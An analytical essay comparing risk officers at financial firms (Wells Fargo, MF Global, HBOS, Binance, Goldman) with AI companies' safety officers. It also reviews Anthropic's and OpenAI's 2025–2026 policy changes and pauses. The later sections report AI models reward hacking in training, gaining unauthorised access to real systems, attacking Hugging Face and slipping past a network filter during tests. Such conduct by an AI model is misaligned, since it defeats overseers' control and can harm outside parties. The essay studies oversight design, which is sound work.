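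The banking crisis gives little support to that last point, which is the usual argument for trusting owners with risk. Aebi and colleagues found no significant link between the value of a chief executive's shares and how well the bank did. They also describe a study by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011), which found that bank chief executives had not sold their shares before the crash and suffered huge losses themselves. These executives had strong financial reasons to avoid a disaster but apparently did not see it coming. Some executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had cashed out large sums in earlier years, which weakened their incentive to be careful, but many bankers seem to have believed that the risks they were taking were sound.

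A founder who is RSO could make the same mistake. After years of working on a model with people he trusts, he could sincerely believe it is safe when it isn't. This is a greater danger than him knowingly approving an unsafe model to protect his fortune. A second opinion from someone who didn't build the model might help, but a veto over his dismissal would not.

The general counsel who approves share sales has a similar advantage over a founder, because she usually gains nothing from the trade. The studies of lawyers and auditors suggest that Kaplan's authority and competence are less useful when he judges his own group's work, though no researcher has tested this with a founder in that position.

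If Anthropic appoints a salaried outsider as RSO, the findings about auditors, lawyers and risk officers will be a better guide to what might go wrong.

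## What investigations of financial firms found

When a financial firm collapses or breaks the law on a large scale, investigators can demand its emails and board minutes and take sworn testimony. They can then trace what happened from one officer's first warning to the outcome, which share price data can't show. But they mostly investigate firms where something went badly wrong, so their reports show how officers lose arguments better than they show how often it happens.

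### Wells Fargo

To meet sales targets, Wells Fargo branch employees sold customers products they didn't need and opened accounts without their permission. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for breaking its sales rules between January 2011 and March 2016. Its independent directors then hired a law firm to investigate, and published the results in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

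The branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank, which Carrie Tolstedt ran. Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, reported to Tolstedt. Russ Anderson also had a "dotted line" to the central risk department, meaning that she was supposed to keep it informed but didn't work for it.

Wells Fargo executives had serious reasons for this arrangement. They believed it had helped the bank come through the 2008 crisis in fairly good condition, and they thought people inside a business understood its risks best. Economists make much the same argument for keeping a supervisor close to the people she supervises.

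Russ Anderson was close enough to learn a great deal, but she passed on little of it. Witnesses described her as "running interference" for Tolstedt. In 2012 she told the head of corporate security that his reports made the problem sound much worse than it was. When central risk staff wanted a presentation to cover the current state of sales practices, she preferred to describe it verbally because regulators would review the slides. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many people the whole division had dismissed. She challenged the internal investigators' figures, and the report went to the directors without a total. It mentioned 230 dismissals, but the division had dismissed 1,327 people in 2014 alone.

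Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer (CRO), was more independent of Tolstedt but had little power over her. He reported to the chief executive, John Stumpf, and could take problems to the board, but he couldn't order a division to change anything. In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the division's West Coast branches, told him that the sales goals were unrealistic. He called the division's executives before the bank's risk management committee that September, and they gave a presentation full of jargon that did not mention unauthorised accounts. Tolstedt then told Stevens to stop talking to Loughlin, who told Stevens that the instruction was ridiculous. In an email that ended "Just thinking out loud," he also asked the executive who set the goals whether they led staff to sell things that weren't in customers' interests.

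After a newspaper exposed the problem in late 2013, Loughlin put it on the list of serious risks he sent to the board. In that year's self-assessment he wrote, "I should have pushed harder." In April 2014 he was surprised to learn that the division was dismissing about a thousand people a year for these violations. But by December he was telling the chair of the risk committee that there was a "good story" about the division's progress, and in February 2015 the bank lowered the risk from high to medium. The Los Angeles city attorney sued three months later.

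Loughlin had access to the board and used it, but Tolstedt controlled all his sources of information, so he ended up passing her reassurances on to the directors. An AI safety officer who sees only the research team's summary of its own tests could do the same in good faith.

#### What followed

Tolstedt left her post in July 2016, and Stumpf resigned that October. Wells Fargo abolished the sales goals, dismissed Russ Anderson for cause and took back or cancelled more than $180 million of senior managers' pay. It also moved 4,100 risk staff from the business divisions to the central risk department in 2016, with another 1,100 to follow.

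The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, later pursued several of these people individually. Loughlin agreed in January 2020 to pay $1.25 million, even though he had lacked power over the division. Russ Anderson contested the charges against her, and in January 2025 the regulator ordered her to pay $10 million and barred her from banking.

The directors were investigating a scandal in which they had played a part. *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (Bloxham, 2017), a Fortune commentary published that week, argued that they had, with minor exceptions, ignored their own central role. They admitted that they should have centralised risk management earlier, demanded more detailed plans and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt, but stressed that nobody had identified sales practices to them as a noteworthy risk before 2014.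 According to the House Financial Services Committee's *Republican Staff Report*, an internal investigation had found an increase in sales manipulation ten years earlier.

### MF Global

MF Global, a commodities broker, went bankrupt on 31 October 2011 with about $1.6 billion of its customers' money missing. It had appointed its first global chief risk officer, Michael Roseman, three years earlier, after a trader in Memphis lost $141 million overnight betting on wheat. Roseman had run risk departments at other financial firms.

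It isn't entirely clear whom Roseman answered to. In *Statement of Michael K. Roseman*, Roseman (2012) told Congress that he reported to the chief executive and regularly briefed the board. The House Financial Services Committee's *Staff Report* (2012) says instead that he reported directly to the board, citing a letter from Roseman's lawyer. The two documents may be using "report" in different senses.

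Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs and former governor of New Jersey, became chairman and chief executive of the broker MF Global in March 2010. He wanted to turn it into an investment bank and needed profits quickly. MF Global made some of its profits by buying government bonds of Italy, Spain, Portugal, Ireland and later Belgium, and using them as collateral for loans that lasted until the bonds matured. The bonds paid more interest than the loans cost, and accounting rules let the company record the profit immediately and take the bonds off its balance sheet.

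Roseman worried about two risks in the trade. A government might default, or the lenders might get nervous and demand more cash as security. In the second case, MF Global could run out of money even if every government eventually paid.

| Date | Limit on the position | What the risk officer did |
|---|---:|---|
| Summer 2010 | $1bn | Roseman urged caution, then agreed the limit with Corzine |
| September 2010 | $4bn | Roseman said any further increase needed the board's approval |
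| November 2010 | $4.75bn | Roseman showed the board how much cash lenders might demand |
| March 2011 | $5.8bn | His successor, Michael Stockman, supported the increase |
| June 2011 | $8.5bn | Stockman supported it if the finance chief ensured there was enough cash |
| August 2011 | No further growth | Stockman warned of the risks, having opposed any increase in July |

In September 2010, the month Roseman insisted on going to the board, Corzine hired a search firm to find another CRO. In November some directors called Roseman's scenarios implausible because they doubted that all the lenders would demand cash at once. The board approved the increase but agreed to look at the limit again early in 2011. That month Corzine also told Roseman that he would report to the chief operating officer, Bradley Abelow, who had been chief of staff when Corzine was governor. Corzine dismissed Roseman in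 January 2011.

The House Financial Services Committee staff concluded that the new reporting line sidelined Roseman and deprived the board of an independent assessment. This is only partly convincing, because the directors heard his assessment in November, debated it and rejected it. The board lost more when he was dismissed, because he was the person most likely to hold the directors to the review they had promised. Under a rule like the one for fund CCOs, Corzine would have needed the independent directors' votes to remove him. They had just sided with Corzine on the bonds and might well have agreed, but they would have had to ask why he wanted a new risk officer in the middle of the argument.

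#### The successor

Stockman had been a senior risk officer at the Swiss bank UBS, and he reported to Abelow from the start. He testified that his duties were "largely the same" as Roseman's (House Financial Services Committee, *The Collapse of MF Global, Part 2*, 2012). He had no formal responsibility for making sure the company had enough cash. His staff estimated how much a crisis might require, and the finance department was responsible for making sure it was available.

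Members of Congress suggested that Corzine had hired a "yes man" in Stockman, who denied it, according to *Former MF Global CRO Stockman a 'yes man', Congress charges*. Stockman's record is mixed. In February 2011 a director, Martin Glynn, told him that he would be under "tremendous pressure" to approve higher limits. In a memo the following month, Stockman recommended a higher limit and called the trade a "unique opportunity", but estimated that it could require up to $761 million in extra cash.

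Stockman changed his mind as European markets fell that summer. On 30 July he wrote to Corzine that he did not support a larger position, and he recommended trades to offset some of the risk. On 11 August he told the board that the company might need as much as $930 million. The directors thought the offsetting trades were too expensive, but they stopped the position from growing and let it shrink as bonds matured.

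So a risk officer's warning probably changed a decision at MF Global, and that officer had a worse reporting line than Roseman had at first. The falling market had made the warning easier to believe. By then, though, the position was about $7.4 billion, four and a half times the company's equity, and it was still $6.3 billion a few weeks before the bankruptcy.

Corzine also made it hard for the directors to refuse him. In June they met without management to discuss his request for a limit of $8.4 billion. During the meeting, he said outside the room that if they didn't think he was the right person, perhaps they should find someone else. They approved $8.5 billion. According to Stockman, who heard it from a colleague, Corzine made a similar remark directly to the directors in August. They might have been willing to overrule him on bonds but not to lose him as chief executive. Meeting without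 management doesn't solve that problem, and an AI company's directors could face it with a founder whom investors consider irreplaceable.

Staff of the committee's Republican majority wrote the report alone. Democratic members published an addendum, but their senior member, Capuano, said he agreed with a number of the report's observations (House Financial Services Committee, *Ranking Member Capuano Releases Addendum to Majority Staff Report on MF Global*, 2012). Roseman's sworn testimony also gives the basic sequence of his warnings and the board's approvals.

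### HBOS

HBOS was a British bank formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland. It nearly collapsed in September 2008, and The Herald puts the cost of its public bailout at £20 billion. Paul Moore ran its regulatory risk department until he lost the job in late 2004. He later said he had warned the bank about its sales culture and how fast it was growing.

Moore said he told the board to slow down and that an executive kept this out of the minutes. According to City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*, he told a parliamentary commission that risk and compliance staff faced threatening behaviour. He also complained that he had to pass his concerns to executives who were responsible for growth and might not act on warnings that would limit it. He said that the chief executive, James Crosby, removed him for raising these concerns and gave the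 senior risk post to a manager from sales.

HBOS said that Moore had lost his post in a reorganisation. It asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate his allegations, and KPMG found that the evidence did not support them. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, which makes its finding less reassuring. Crosby said in 2009 that the allegations had no substance, though he resigned that day as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, the UK's financial regulator. Moore settled his legal claim and accepted a confidentiality clause, so no tribunal decided between the two accounts.

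The bank's failure did not necessarily settle the matter. *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, March 2009) published Moore's memo to Parliament and concluded that managers had ignored his warning and punished him for giving it. Van Deventer ran a company that sold risk software, and he relied on one side's account.

UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013) summarises the parliamentary commission's harsh criticism of the bank's leaders and its finding that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made the bank insolvent by themselves. Much of Moore's work, however, concerned how the retail business sold products to customers. The collapse therefore supports his general complaint about growth and a culture that resisted challenge, but it doesn't show that acting on his findings about retail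 sales would have saved the bank. It also doesn't show why Crosby removed him.

Moore's dismissal in 2004 drew little public attention until the bank had failed, and by then everyone involved had a reputation to protect. If independent directors had voted on his removal, with written reasons from both sides, there would at least have been a record from the time.

### Binance

Samuel Lim, the first chief compliance officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, took part in the misconduct he was supposed to prevent. He held the post from April 2018 until at least January 2022. These findings come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), which settled a case brought by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Lim neither admitted nor denied the findings, and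 the settlement bars him from denying them in public.

From June 2019, Binance said it was restricting customers in the United States, where it had not registered as the law required. The court found that Lim had helped customers get around the restrictions. Staff acting on his instructions helped valuable American clients open "new" accounts with new identity documents. He also assured a state regulator that the company had controls against money laundering, but months later acknowledged in writing that the company did not screen for money laundering. He understood the rules well, and in his messages he discussed the risk that individuals could be liable for breaking them.

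Samuel Lim, Binance's former chief compliance officer, agreed to pay $1.5 million (CFTC, *Binance Former Chief Compliance Officer, Samuel Lim, Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million*, 2023). American agencies imposed penalties of more than $4.3 billion on Binance and sent in outside monitors (Compliance Week, *All Samuel Lim articles*). Caroline Pham, a CFTC commissioner, told Nicodemus (2023) that she expected more cases against compliance officers but thought regulators should reserve them for "egregious conduct".

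Protecting Lim from dismissal would have made things worse, since independence helps only if the officer wants to enforce the rules. But independent directors could have questioned or replaced him. In the settlement, the CFTC required Binance and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, to certify that the company would have a board with independent members, along with audit and compliance committees. A company that gives its officer more protection from the chief executive also needs someone else who can investigate and remove that officer.

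### Firms that did better

In March 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group, financial regulators from five countries, compared eleven large banks and securities firms, some of which had already lost enormous sums on American mortgages while others had largely avoided trouble.

The regulators found that managers at the more successful firms shared information about risk quickly across departments. Some spotted the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to reduce it while other investors were still buying. At firms that did badly, layers of management sometimes delayed or distorted bad news on its way up. Those firms also relied heavily on credit ratings to value complex mortgage securities, while the better firms had their own specialists value them. Some of the better firms also sold a small part of a holding to find out what it was worth.

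In its second report, in October 2009, the group addressed the standing of risk officers more directly, criticising arrangements that gave status and influence to risk takers at the expense of independent risk managers.

These comparisons are useful because they include firms that avoided the worst losses, but the regulators did not say which firms followed each practice. The regulators also knew which firms had lost money when they judged them, so a bank that held few mortgages by luck might have looked well managed. Still, the findings are consistent with Loughlin's experience at Wells Fargo, where bad news had to pass through the division responsible for it.

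#### A decision that changed in time

Goldman Sachs is one of the best-documented cases of a control executive changing a firm's course. By mid-December 2006, its mortgage business had lost money for about ten trading days in a row. David Viniar, the chief financial officer, whose job included overseeing the risk department, called the mortgage traders and risk staff to a meeting on 14 December, where they decided to reduce the firm's exposure to mortgages. Federal investigators later published the internal messages that followed. Goldman's mortgage losses were much smaller than most rivals'.

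Viniar lacked the independence of a fund's CCO because he answered to the chief executive and owned a lot of Goldman stock. But he was one of the most senior people in the firm, and staff who didn't work for the traders checked the value of the traders' positions every day. When he called the meeting, nobody could tell him that the losses were implausible. Roseman had only scenarios of what might happen, as an AI safety officer usually would.

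But Goldman reduced its risk partly by selling mortgage securities to clients, and in 2010 it paid $550 million to settle charges that it had misled investors in one mortgage product. A bank's risk officer protects the bank, so executives have good reason to listen when their own money is in danger. An AI safety officer also has to protect people outside the company, so executives may find her warnings easier to ignore.

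### The cases compared

| Officer | Reporting line | Board access | Removal | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russ Anderson, Wells Fargo | Head of the division she checked | Helped shape what directors saw | Directors dismissed her after the scandal | Led risk management inside the division |
| Loughlin, Wells Fargo | Chief executive | Regular and direct | Kept his post through the scandal | Could advise and escalate, not give orders |
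| Roseman, MF Global | Chief executive or board (accounts differ), then the operating chief | Presented his scenarios in person | Chief executive dismissed him after four months of disagreement | Agreed smaller limits with the chief executive |
| Stockman, MF Global | Operating chief | Presented his warnings in August 2011 | Still in post as the crisis began | Advised on limits; no formal charge of cash |
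| Moore, HBOS | Executives responsible for growth, by his account | Warned the board, by his account | Lost his post; the two sides dispute why | Could investigate and warn |
| Lim, Binance | Not recorded in the court order | Settlement required a board with independent members | Left by 2023; reason not recorded | Enough to direct staff around the rules |
| Viniar, Goldman Sachs | Chief executive | Senior enough to brief directors himself | Chief executive kept him | Could call traders in and press for a smaller position |

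The table doesn't support a simple ranking of reporting lines. Loughlin and Viniar both answered to the chief executive, but the results were very different. Roseman and Stockman both reached the board, and the directors acted on a warning only after the market had begun to confirm it. Dismissal seems to have mattered most at MF Global, where it removed a well-informed critic when the position was less than two-thirds of its eventual size. The cases fit the statistical findings on bank risk officers fairly well, since simply having such an officer achieved little in any of them.

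### Why failures are easier to find

Suppose risk officers object to 100 dangerous deals. Executives drop 60 and go ahead with 40, and one in ten of those 40 ends in disaster. Investigators will write four reports, each describing an officer whom executives ignored. A reader of those reports could easily conclude that executives always ignore their risk officers, even though these executives listened 60 times out of 100.

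The reports would also leave out the thirty-six deals that went ahead over an objection and turned out fine. Some of them turned out fine by luck, but in others the officer was probably too cautious. Without those deals, it's hard to tell how often an objection should stop a deal.

Investigators don't examine every failure. Andrew Green, a barrister who reviewed how regulators had handled HBOS, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that enforcement staff had worried about losing cases and had asked whether they would win before deciding whether to investigate. This discouraged action against senior bankers. By April 2013 the regulator had fined and banned only one of them, Peter Cummings, who had run the corporate division.

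Hindsight can also mislead investigators. The lawyers at Wells Fargo searched more than 35 million documents, and in a collection that large, someone has usually warned about almost everything. Investigators who know what went wrong can pick out the warning that came true and overlook the ones that didn't.

Roseman's warnings were only partly borne out. He had feared a default, but in February 2012, three months after the bankruptcy, Stockman testified that none of the governments had defaulted on the bonds in MF Global's trade and that every bond to reach maturity had paid in full. Roseman's fear about demands for cash was well founded. He had shown the directors estimates of those demands a year before the collapse, so his claim to have seen the danger doesn't depend on memory.

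Companies could make successful objections easier to study by recording them in the same way. The officer would write down what executives proposed, what she expected to go wrong and what the executives changed. Few banks would publish these records, since they might embarrass the bank or help someone suing it. But directors could read them every year, and an outside reviewer could check whether the officer had ever stopped anything important.

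## What the public record shows of AI safety officers at work

No published account appears to show an AI safety officer blocking a launch or training run that the chief executive wanted. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies have little reason to announce that an officer prevailed over the chief executive, and if the matter was settled in a private conversation, there may be no record of it.

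Since 2024, AI developers have disclosed several times when they broke their own safety rules, rewrote them or halted work. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which usually writes that "we" made a decision, so outsiders can often tell what changed but not who decided.

### Four shortfalls in the first year

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported four shortfalls:

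- It had finished its latest round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the tasks in its test of model autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- Tests in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold safety margin in the policy, which was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous.

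Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three-day delay. It is less obvious for the missing techniques, because testing without them can make a model look safer than it is. However, Anthropic had disclosed that problem in an internal report and thought any error was probably small.

Anthropic then loosened some of the rules, extending the three-month limit to six months and replacing the sixfold margin with a duty to make informal estimates. Anthropic explains in the change log to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often instead of well. A large enough increase in computing power would still have triggered new tests sooner. Anthropic also gave the RSO more duties and began tracking missing test techniques systematically.

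These changes may well have been sensible, but a bank that missed a regulator's deadline could not extend the deadline itself. Anthropic reported the shortfalls in the same month that Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish as RSO. It did not say whether either man had found the problems, and nobody is known to have held back a model because of the shortfalls.

### Changing the rules as models improved

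On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state. The new version extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. For example, the company no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled engineer from stealing a model for his own reasons.

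Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the danger came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing them was more likely to cause this than a theft was. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk.

Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, complained that the company had quietly weakened the standard just before having to meet it. His complaint about timing holds even if Anthropic was right about insiders. Under the old wording, someone might have had to decide whether the company's security was good enough and perhaps delay the launch, but the new wording made that question easier to answer.

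Under Anthropic's current procedure, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer (RSO) propose policy changes for the board to approve. If the company followed that procedure in 2025, Kaplan, as RSO, helped propose the narrower standard. An officer with this role can avoid having to enforce a rule against his colleagues by helping rewrite it.

#### The end of the pause commitment

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training in version 3.0 of its policy. It had originally written that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

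Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models were nearing the policy's danger thresholds, but it could not tell from its tests whether they had crossed them. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. It also thought it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a report from the research organisation RAND that said protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

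Its main argument was that if Anthropic paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because an admission could have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Kaplan publicly defended the change, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been reporting to Kaplan a year earlier. Kaplan's defense is the clearest public evidence of where he stood in any of these episodes, and he favored removing the constraint. He may have been right, but outsiders can't tell from this whether he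 would resist a chief executive he disagreed with.

Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had "importantly broke[n] promises, that people relied upon", although he thanked it for saying so in advance. GovAI was more forgiving, although it thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and a clause in the old policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. GovAI preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. It also suggested that Anthropic could require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

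Anthropic remains free to pause, and still commits to delaying a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other circumstances, a responsible scaling officer can argue for a pause but can't point to a rule that requires one.

In May 2026 Anthropic also changed its threshold for models that could help make novel weapons, from a model that could "significantly help" an attacker to one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said the new wording matched the danger more closely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company reported in August that its models might give significant help to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. That conclusion would have been much harder to reach under the old wording.

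### An eleven-month gap in the safeguards

Anthropic's most serious known lapse may be one that began in May 2025, the same month as the narrower security standard. The company pays contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers. Until April 2026, the contractors' platforms lacked the classifiers, programs that Anthropic runs with its models to block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

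According to The Next Web, this happened because a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find a dangerous conversation later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic eventually had a Claude model search them, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

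The lapse looks like a breach of the RSP, whether or not Anthropic classes it as one. The October 2024 version allowed lighter safeguards for internal use, testing and trusted users, but required access controls and monitoring. These platforms lacked the monitoring. Outside vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic says many of them could not have screened out even an attacker with basic skills.

The responsible scaling officer was supposed to catch such a problem. But he could not have objected to a gap he didn't know about, and a board veto over his dismissal would not have revealed it. The chief risk officer at Wells Fargo had a similar difficulty when he relied on one division for his information.

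Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. The chief executive and the RSO had to approve the report, which did not cover the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. In August Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

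#### A disagreement over a rating

The August report contains perhaps the best public evidence of an internal dispute. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. It believed its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it was uncertain after models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, so it chose the higher rating.

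Anthropic had also given its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages and documents and asked it to look for omissions in the draft. Anthropic published the model's review, which described the rating decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

The more cautious side won, but Kaplan could have supported it, opposed it, or settled the matter with the chief executive. A rating is also easier to change than a launch date. A model that spent 24 minutes on its review is an unusual source, although Anthropic called its criticisms fair.

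thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for the disclosures, some of which he found alarming, and said he had been wrong to be sceptical of such reports. His favourable view depends on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst problems.

### Anthropic's halts in 2026

Anthropic stopped or reversed work several times in 2026. Most of what is known comes from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026.

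In February Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview, a powerful model that it later offered to selected organisations. The model was being trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks, and had begun to show signs of "reward hacking", or earning rewards without doing the work properly. For example, it addressed notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the tasks.

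In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. Teams were producing new tasks faster than the company could vet them, and some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's private reasoning, which could teach the model to hide that reasoning. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and reinstated them only after fixing them. It later found that some human reviewers had dismissed valid warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms.

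Also in April, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work. This is the closest example in the public record of an oversight function interrupting the business. Anthropic does not say who authorised the security team to do this, but it is very unlikely that 150 engineers were reassigned without the chief executive's support.

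The company also introduced a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before wider internal use as an agent, according to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had a section on review before internal deployment. A review like this helps an officer somewhat, because it delays wider use even if no one is willing to object, but a day is a short time to examine a model that took months to build.

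#### The summer incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets in a cybersecurity test. They had been told they had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had escaped from a sealed test environment prompted Anthropic to look for such incidents in July. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in one of its tests. Outsiders therefore helped bring both sets of incidents to light.

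It is less clear whether anyone inside had noticed earlier. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked whether staff at Anthropic or Irregular, a company involved in the tests, had seen unusual activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office said Anthropic had not addressed the question about earlier signs when Casar first asked it on 10 August.

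Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. By the end of August, it had resumed the tests and most of the training with new safeguards, including a program that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

Anthropic does not mention the RSO in its August account. Kaplan may have ordered all of these halts, or he may have learned of some afterwards. As chief science officer, he probably had a say over training apart from any power the RSP gave him.

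### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI halted more work than Anthropic that summer. In July a large group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* in September that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Casar's office cited the hold when it asked whether Anthropic would do the same until METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had finished an independent review. Outsiders can therefore use one company's pause to put pressure on another.

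A second pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of those models with software tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

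On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

A safety officer with a veto is supposed to be able to cause a delay like this, but several people or groups at OpenAI could have caused it. The head of preparedness, who leads the company's work on severe risks, could have warned against the launch. The Safety Advisory Group could have recommended a delay, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, could have accepted the recommendation. The board's safety committee could have ordered a delay. The news reports do not show who made the decision.

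Altman's reason for stopping matters for the next model. If he accepted his advisers' recommendation, the safeguard depends on his accepting the next one too. If the committee forced him to stop, it has shown that it can do so again. He might also have decided on his own that a model that ignores its instructions would be bad for customers. Axios reported in August that OpenAI intended to rewrite its safety rules after the attack, so the people responsible for the next decision may have different powers.

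### Who has reviewed Anthropic's compliance

METR has published reviews of parts of both of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research. It released its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to amend the public report to reflect the changes covered in the update. The process seems to have led to changes in the report, though METR advised readers to rely on its original review.

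The second review came out in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

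Anthropic could veto publication of the October review and redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. These terms are weaker than the RSP's terms for a formal external review, which let reviewers publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms. The Next Web reported in August that the LTBT had not used its power to request an outside review.

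METR was assessing the risks, not checking whether Anthropic had followed its own policy. In the RSP, Anthropic promises a yearly outside review of its compliance but doesn't promise to publish the results. Apparently no such review is public, and Anthropic mentions none in its log of policy updates, last revised in May 2026. Reviewers may have delivered one privately.

A published review could establish, for example, whether the RSO approved each Risk Report, whether the board received its quarterly updates on possible noncompliance, and whether anyone investigated the contractor gap as a breach.

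Without a published review, outsiders have to look for breaches themselves. In April 2026 critics argued that Anthropic had probably broken version 3.0 of its policy by giving Mythos Preview to its first outside partners weeks before publishing a risk analysis. The policy required the analysis when the company "publicly" deployed a much more capable model, but it did not define "publicly", and interpreting the word was the RSO's job. Anthropic revised the rules on such analyses in May, so this may be another dispute that ended with new wording and without a public ruling on what the old wording required.

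### The officer, the executives or outsiders?

A halt could result from an officer's authority, the executives' own choice or outside pressure. These causes could also combine, since an officer may be much more persuasive when a senator starts asking questions.

| Halt | Known trigger | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undoes three days of training, February | Signs of reward hacking | Internal decision; no known outside demand |
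| Anthropic freezes changes to training tasks, April | Faulty tasks and accidental training on the model's reasoning | Internal decision; no known outside demand |
| Anthropic moves engineers to security, April | Concern that risks were growing faster than defences | Security team directed the effort; whoever authorised it is unknown |
| Anthropic pauses tests and some training, summer | Incidents found after OpenAI's disclosure | Outsiders prompted the investigation; whoever ordered the halt is unknown |
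| OpenAI pauses training, August | Attack on Hugging Face | The victim disclosed the attack first; whoever ordered the halt is unclear |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | An agent's escape, and possibly earlier incidents | Pressure and internal concern are hard to separate |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests | Safety concerns played a part; whoever decided is unclear |

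Outside pressure is the easiest of the three to detect, because disclosures and letters are dated. Anthropic's rollback and freeze came months before its summer incidents, so the incidents can't have caused them. Anthropic's July investigation followed OpenAI's disclosure, which the company says prompted it.

Pressure on executives can also work without a letter. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that departing from its safety commitments could cause a crisis among its employees and the public, according to the Turkish news report *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja* from TRT Haber. Executives preparing to sell shares would have had good commercial reasons to stop a dangerous test even if no safety officer had asked them.

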